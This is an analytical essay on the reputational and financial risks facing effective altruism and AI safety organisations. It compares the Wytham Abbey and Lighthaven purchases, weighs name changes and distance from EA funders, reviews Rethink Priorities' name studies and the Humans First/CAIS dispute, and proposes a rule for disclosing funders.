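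Lightcone was responsible for choosing its customers, although it had not chosen the speakers. People within AI safety have also criticized it for hosting an event with Sam Altman, whom some in the field consider one of the people creating the danger. To satisfy both sets of critics, a venue would have to refuse a wide range of guests and lose income and probably some useful arguments. Without a published booking policy, a host will find each decision harder to defend.

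The press treated Lighthaven as an EA venue, and so did the estate's lawyers, who described the inn as a planned retreat centre for the EA community. Yet most of the purchase money came from a loan linked to Tallinn, and Habryka had been losing faith in the movement. According to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, he closed Lightcone's shared offices partly because he had much less trust in the combined EA, AI alignment and rationalist community, especially after FTX. The coverage still associated EA groups that had never used Lighthaven with a festival they had not organised.

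### Lightcone's finances since then

In late 2024 Lightcone asked the public for about $3 million to run LessWrong and Lighthaven for a year. It needed wider support than in any earlier year because of a "shifting funding landscape", according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Good Ventures had by then stopped funding Lightcone as part of a wider withdrawal from some areas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation would have covered less than half of that year's target.

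Lightcone launched another public appeal a year later. Habryka's *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (2025) argued that large funders had cut their support because of political constraints, not because they doubted Lightcone's effectiveness. This is Lightcone's own explanation, and the funders might give a different one. If it is right, the loss is partly reputational, since the funders were avoiding association with Lightcone rather than objecting to its work.

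It is hard to say how much the Manifest coverage contributed. Dustin Moskovitz complained that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed, which could describe a venue, but he didn't name one. Lightcone had also publicly criticised its funders and was dealing with a clawback suit. Any of these could have lost it support even without an article in The Guardian.

### How the two venues compare

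| | Wytham Abbey | Lighthaven |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About £14.9 million ($20 million) | $20 million loan and about $3 million more, including renovation |
| Appearance | Listed manor house with battlements and 23 acres | Former inn in downtown Berkeley |
| Ownership | A charity that housed many other projects; bought with grants | Lightcone, with a loan secured on the property |
| Usage | Workshops and retreats for two years | Conferences, research programmes and outside bookings since it opened |
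| Resale value | £6 million in 2025 | Untested; Habryka assumed $20 million |
| Main complaint | Luxury | Guests and FTX's money |
| Who bore the criticism | Effective Ventures, CEA, Open Philanthropy and EA in general | Lightcone, Manifest's organisers and EA in general |

Wytham Abbey and Lighthaven cost similar amounts, so price doesn't explain why only the abbey became a symbol of extravagance. The abbey looks like a rich person's home, and its owner belonged to a movement that had become known for asking people to buy mosquito nets. A plain building would have avoided most of this criticism, but not the complaint about Manifest, which concerned the people at the event.

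Ownership affected how the venues coped. Effective Ventures depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its income, so it could hardly refuse a request to sell. Lightcone had income from bookings to help repay its loan, and no single donor could close the venue by changing its mind. That independence helped Lighthaven survive but also left other groups with less influence over a venue whose bookings could embarrass them.

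### How much harm would outweigh the loss?

The abbey's capital loss of £8.9 million was worth about $12 million at the exchange rate Good Ventures used for the grants. Suppose outsiders associated the abbey with groups whose work was worth $200 million a year. Under the formula for harm to others, the reputational damage would match the capital loss if those groups lost 6% of their output for one year or 3% for two. If the coverage affected only community groups whose work was worth $50 million a year, they would have had to lose 12% for two years.

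Lost donations are another way to judge the size of the harm. If each donor whom the abbey put off would have given £5,000 a year for ten years, 178 lost donors would equal the capital loss. New pledges to give 10% of income fell by about 650 between the years before FTX's collapse and 2023, so the abbey would have had to cause more than a quarter of that fall. That share seems too high, given that a multibillion-dollar fraud was in the news at the same time. But lost donors were only part of the harm. Community organisers had to defend the abbey while some were losing their own funding, and some potential partners may have stayed away.

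The harm to others could therefore have been as large as the capital loss, but nobody has shown that it was. The coverage came so soon after FTX's collapse that surveys and donation records can't separate its effects from those of the collapse.

Most of the harm had already happened by 2024, so even a very large harm would not by itself have justified selling. Open Philanthropy should have counted the full expected harm when deciding whether to buy, because it could still have avoided that harm by funding a less conspicuous building. For example, a 10% chance of causing $12 million of harm would have added $1.2 million to the expected cost, which is substantial for a project whose real cost the team put in the low millions.

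### Questions to ask before funding a venue

- How many events will take place each year, and which of them would happen anyway? A list of groups willing to sign up for dates is better evidence than a general belief that events are valuable.
- What would renting cost for the same events? The comparison should include staff, repairs, empty weeks and the return that the money could earn elsewhere.
- Can the project rent for a year first? A trial would show the demand before anyone buys a building, though a rented site may be less convenient.
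- What would the building fetch within six months in a bad market? An independent valuer should answer this before the purchase. If the answer is less than half the price, the funder should treat much of the purchase as spending.
- Does the building already have permission for conferences? If not, the estimate should include the months of limited use.
- What would a photograph of it suggest to someone who knows nothing about the project? If the answer is luxury, the funder should ask what a plainer building would lose in usefulness.
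- Whose name will appear in the story? The funder should ask those groups for their views before the purchase, even if they won't own or use the venue.
- Who decides which events and speakers to accept, and under what written rule? The rule should cover outside organisers who hire the space.
- Who pays if the project closes? A lender, a parent charity and the original donor may each assume that another of them will cover the loss.
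- Will the owner publish its reasons and main figures when it buys? Effective Ventures planned to wait until the abbey was ready to take bookings, and its critics told the story first.

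## Choosing a name and keeping a distance

A project can limit the harm from a scandal involving its donor or movement by choosing what to call itself and whose money to take. Its options range from using the EA name openly to refusing every grant with an EA connection. These choices protect against different harms. A project that changes its name can still face a clawback, and one that changes funders will still be associated with EA if it keeps "effective altruism" in its title.

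| Option | What it can prevent | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the EA name | Suspicion that the project is hiding its origins | Every link outsiders already make | Partners who won't appear next to the name |
| Call it AI safety only | First impressions based on EA's reputation | Funders, staff and history | Some recruits who come through EA |
| Become a separate legal body | Another project's debts, lawsuits and inquiries | Shared donors and people | Its own trustees, accounts and lawyers |
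| Seek other funders | Dependence on one donor | Past grants | Months of fundraising, and the new donors' own scandals |
| Refuse EA-linked money | New financial ties | Past grants and personal ties | Much of the money available for AI safety |

### Who has moved, and why

eNCA reported that Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism sees the recent scrutiny as a chance to open up rather than retreat, because people are now curious about the movement. The forum post *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* gives another reason to stay with EA. It acknowledges a case for a new, morally driven movement devoted only to advanced AI, but argues that building one would probably be slow, confusing and unsuccessful. That argument is about movements, though, and a training course can drop the EA label without founding a new one.

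BlueDot Impact did roughly that with the course it took over from EA Cambridge. Student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT also recruit under their own names. A separate group lets a computer science student learn about AI without joining a movement that also has views on charity. That would be useful even if EA had never had a scandal.

80,000 Hours legally separated from Effective Ventures for the sake of its independence, but it kept its name, which had never included "EA".

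Open Philanthropy said its new name, Coefficient Giving, reflected its shift from serving mainly one donor to working with many. The old name hadn't mentioned effective altruism either, so changing it was unlikely to remove that label. In 2026, Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gave both names and still described the funder as rooted in effective altruism.

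Anthropic's leaders have denied ties to EA, but the eNCA article that reports Dario Amodei's denial also describes his early role in the movement and his sister's marriage to one of its leading proponents. A broad denial invites reporters to list such ties. Stating what the connection was and when it ended would give them less to contradict.

Some people want distance for reasons unrelated to scandal. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that EA is too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI take over from humans. A project that agrees should look for different funders and perhaps different staff, since a new name would fix neither problem.

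A project can refuse money selectively. One volunteer network that warns the public about AI accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives, and publishes the policy. Refusing all EA-linked money is much more expensive. If a project with a $1 million budget gave up $600,000 from EA-linked donors and couldn't replace it, the remaining $400,000 would have to do 2.5 times as much good per dollar to make up for the loss. If it replaced half the lost money, each dollar would still have to do about 1.4 times as much. New partners might make that possible for a policy group that nobody is currently willing to meet, but probably not for a research team whose papers already get a fair reading.

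### What experiments on names found

Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies of how the public responds to EA-related names and descriptions. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work.

In one study, about 1,200 British adults read names with short descriptions and rated how much they liked each on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, and effective giving 5.65, with effective altruism about the same as effective giving. Longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, scored lowest at 4.75. An estimated 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, but only 61% would rate it above effective giving.

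In the second study, three groups totaling about 2,100 American adults saw only the names, only the descriptions, or both. Most names scored lower alone than with a description, apparently because people who didn't know what a name meant gave a neutral answer. "Effective giving" did well even without an explanation, and longtermism did badly in all three groups. A project with an obscure name may therefore gain more from a clear sentence about its work than from a new name.

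The third study varied how activists might describe a cause. About 1,400 American adults each saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of eight causes. For AI, the moderate version described ensuring safety "through research and regulation", and the more controversial one mentioned human extinction. Controversial wording generally scored lower. The difference was large for factory farming and digital minds, but close to zero for climate change and pandemics.

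These results are hard to guess in advance. Rethink Priorities set up six prediction markets on which name or cause would do better, and four of them favoured the wrong one. For example, traders gave effective giving a 72% chance of beating AI safety. A project's staff probably can't rely on intuition to choose a name.

The studies offer little evidence about scandals, though. Very few members of the public can explain what EA is, so most respondents were judging unfamiliar words and ideas rather than a reputation. Everyone in the British study also rated several items side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences. Averages can hide dislike among particular audiences. Republicans tended to like all eight causes less than Democrats did, and a reader of one conservative newsletter commented that people in the firearms world had learned to distrust the word "safety".

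A project could test whether naming its EA-linked funder deters applicants by showing the name to half the visitors to its course page. Everyone would get the full funding details before enrolling. If 10% of visitors normally apply, the project would need about 3,200 visitors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. BlueDot could probably attract that many, but a small fellowship would have to pool its results with others.

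### Whether separate funders and intermediaries shield a donor

Dustin Moskovitz learned from FTX that a second large funder doesn't protect the first one's reputation. Having another funder can still protect a grantee's budget, as other supporters did for the Alignment Research Center when it gave up its FTX grant.

Moskovitz also doubts that intermediaries shield a donor. He once proposed giving an endowment to an independent grantmaker so that he could tell critics he had no control over the choice of projects. Open Philanthropy's staff told him it was naive to expect critics to accept this, and he came to agree.

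Moskovitz gave the example of Chesa Boudin, the San Francisco district attorney whom voters removed in 2022. In 2019, Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but he wrote that he was still known, and largely reviled, in the city for supporting him, and that a public correction helped only a little.

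This is one donor's account. Critics have more to gain from naming a billionaire than from naming someone who gave $20,000, so an intermediary may protect a little-known donor quite well. Oliver Habryka agreed that an endowment would not have protected Moskovitz, and added that putting layers between a donor and a project to avoid association reduces trust. He still favoured endowments, because a grantmaker that no longer needs the donor's approval can make its own decisions.

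Others in the discussion were more hopeful that projects could gain distance gradually. One said many think tanks probably began with a single funder and later earned their own reputations. Another cited Wild Animal Initiative, which grew out of some of EA's strangest discussions but now looks to most outsiders like an ordinary scientific research group. These are impressions, but they fit Tirole's theory of collective reputation, since outsiders can judge such groups by their work.

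### The Humans First dispute

Humans First, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, tried to create distance with new leaders and a new political identity. Critics accuse it of hiding its ties to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and policy work on AI risk.

The main facts about the origin of Humans First are largely undisputed. Joe Allen, then a correspondent on the pro-Trump programme *War Room*, told Transformer that he discussed the idea with CAIS's leaders in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 Oliver Zhang, CAIS's managing director, and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First. Transformer cites NBC's report that CAIS "incubated" the group and gave it a loan, which it was to repay from later donations.

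Open Philanthropy gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Moskovitz's money therefore helped build the organisation that launched Humans First, but that doesn't show that any of it went into the loan.

Humans First began as a nonpartisan group with separate organisers for the left and the right. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the conservative side. In April the group rebranded as a conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair.

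The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a fake grassroots movement that EA had built to infiltrate the right. It said the founders had not advertised their jobs at CAIS and that the group's website did not mention them. It also called the group a "censorship vehicle", which is how the newsletter interpreted the group's support for AI regulation. David Sacks promoted a version of the charge on X.

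Humans First disclosed its connection to CAIS when asked, though someone who didn't ask could easily have missed it. At a town hall in New York in March, a reporter for Spitfire News asked where the money came from, and an organiser answered that CAIS had incubated the group. The group's website said that it was now independent.

Kremer defends Humans First by saying it takes no money from Moskovitz. She told the Washington Examiner in May that he hadn't donated to CAIS for several years and that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined. It may well have been a separate legal body by then, but Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another AI safety group and recommended Kremer, said people at CAIS had asked him who could lead the conservative side. By the summer Humans First still hadn't repaid the loan. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was, and the group didn't answer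 a question about other funders.

She told Transformer that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. That is plausible for someone from the Tea Party, and it makes her an unlikely agent of effective altruism. A conservative member of Humans First who is also an effective altruist called Sacks's attack a misrepresentation.

The charge of "astroturf" is partly right about who started Humans First, but the protesters were real. One critic claimed, apparently wrongly, that a photograph showed AI-generated people. Transformer's reporter met more than 30 people at a protest against a data centre in New Jersey, where local residents had joined forces with Humans First. The protesters held a range of political views, and most of those interviewed knew little about the group beyond its name.

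The rebrand didn't satisfy the critics. Kremer said it was practical, because the left and the right use different language and organise differently, but Transformer concluded that the criticism had played a significant part. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan group, left. In August a source told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any access or influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). In October the group published an "America First" AI policy platform (Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026).

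The new identity distanced Humans First from EA, but it also brought new associations that exposed the group's local partners to a different reputational risk. An opponent of regulation compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the New Jersey protest, learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. Some progressives had already told her they were worried about the group's conservative ties.

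### Choosing a name or hiding a tie

From the New World's *the past and future of ai safety* complains that EA-funded policy groups had neutral, official-sounding names, such as the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, and that legislators didn't know better. A name that describes the work is fair, even if it leaves out the funders. The Heritage Foundation's name doesn't mention its donors either. But the complaint is partly right, because a busy legislator may have little besides the name to go on. The group can solve this by disclosing its funders at the first meeting.

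A project is concealing something when it uses its name to stop people learning facts that would change their decisions. It is fair for a course to drop "EA" from its name because it teaches only AI safety, but not to then tell a university that it has no EA connection when an EA-linked donor pays most of its bills. Using an intermediary to keep a donor's name out of the accounts is also concealment, even if everything the project publishes is true.

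By this standard, the evidence shows that Humans First's disclosure was incomplete, but it doesn't prove that the group tried to deceive anyone. Its refusal to give the size of the loan is the weakest part of its defence, especially since it asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their biggest investors, and so should expect questions about its own funding.

Words such as "independent" and "grassroots" need particular care because they are claims about money and control. In September 2026 Crozier put "independent" in quotation marks in a headline about groups whose backers were allies of Anthropic. "Our donors have no say in what we publish" is easier to defend than "we are independent", provided the grant agreements confirm it.

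A project that hides a tie and is found out can suffer more damage than one that is open about it, because it faces a charge of dishonesty on top of the original embarrassment. Partners who knew about the tie can tell their boards that they considered it, but those who didn't know look careless, may feel deceived, and have reason to wonder what else the project left out. The suspicion can also spread to honest groups with similarly neutral names.

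Suppose a project has 100 possible partners. If it discloses an EA-linked donor, 10 refuse to work with it. If it hides the donor, none refuse at first, but 40 leave if they find out. Hiding the donor then loses more partners on average if the chance of discovery is above 25%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for AI safety. But discovery is likely when a funder publishes its grants and anyone can look up who incorporated a company. The Dossier linked Humans First's founders to CAIS within months.

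Openness about a project's ties mainly helps with partners, recruits and officials who haven't made up their minds. Hiding a tie would wrong these people even if they never found out. Openness won't satisfy determined opponents, who can use published grants to draw up lists of grantees.

### A disclosure rule

A grantee could adopt this rule and publish it with its funding statement:

- Name every donor or lender that provided at least 5% of last year's income, and give the amount. Count loans, free office space and staff whom another organisation pays.
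- Name any organisation that founded or incubated the project, and say when the two separated and what ties remain.
- If a major donor is an intermediary that gets most of its money from one source, name that source too.
- List directors and senior staff who work for a major donor or did so in the past three years.
- Give the statement to partners before they lend their names, to candidates before they accept a job, and to officials at the first meeting.
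- Correct the statement within 30 days of a change, and keep ended ties on it for three years.

A project with an income of $1 million would have to name anyone who gave $50,000 or more, so most small donors would keep their privacy. If a larger donor has a good reason to stay anonymous, such as threats to their family, the project can give the size of the gift in its statement and say that it is withholding the donor's name. The project should refuse if the donor also wants the gift itself kept secret, or if the gift is so large that partners couldn't judge the project without knowing who gave it.

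Under this rule, Humans First would have disclosed on its website from the start that CAIS staff founded it in January 2026 and how much CAIS had lent it. It would also have told Spaziani about its chair and its lender before the protest. A campaign group should also add a line about its leaders' best-known past work, because disclosing funding ties wouldn't reveal a chair's political history.

The statement should also appear wherever the tie matters, since few people look for a funding page. For example, where Transformer's article on Humans First described Coefficient Giving's grants to CAIS, it also disclosed that Coefficient Giving was Transformer's primary funder.
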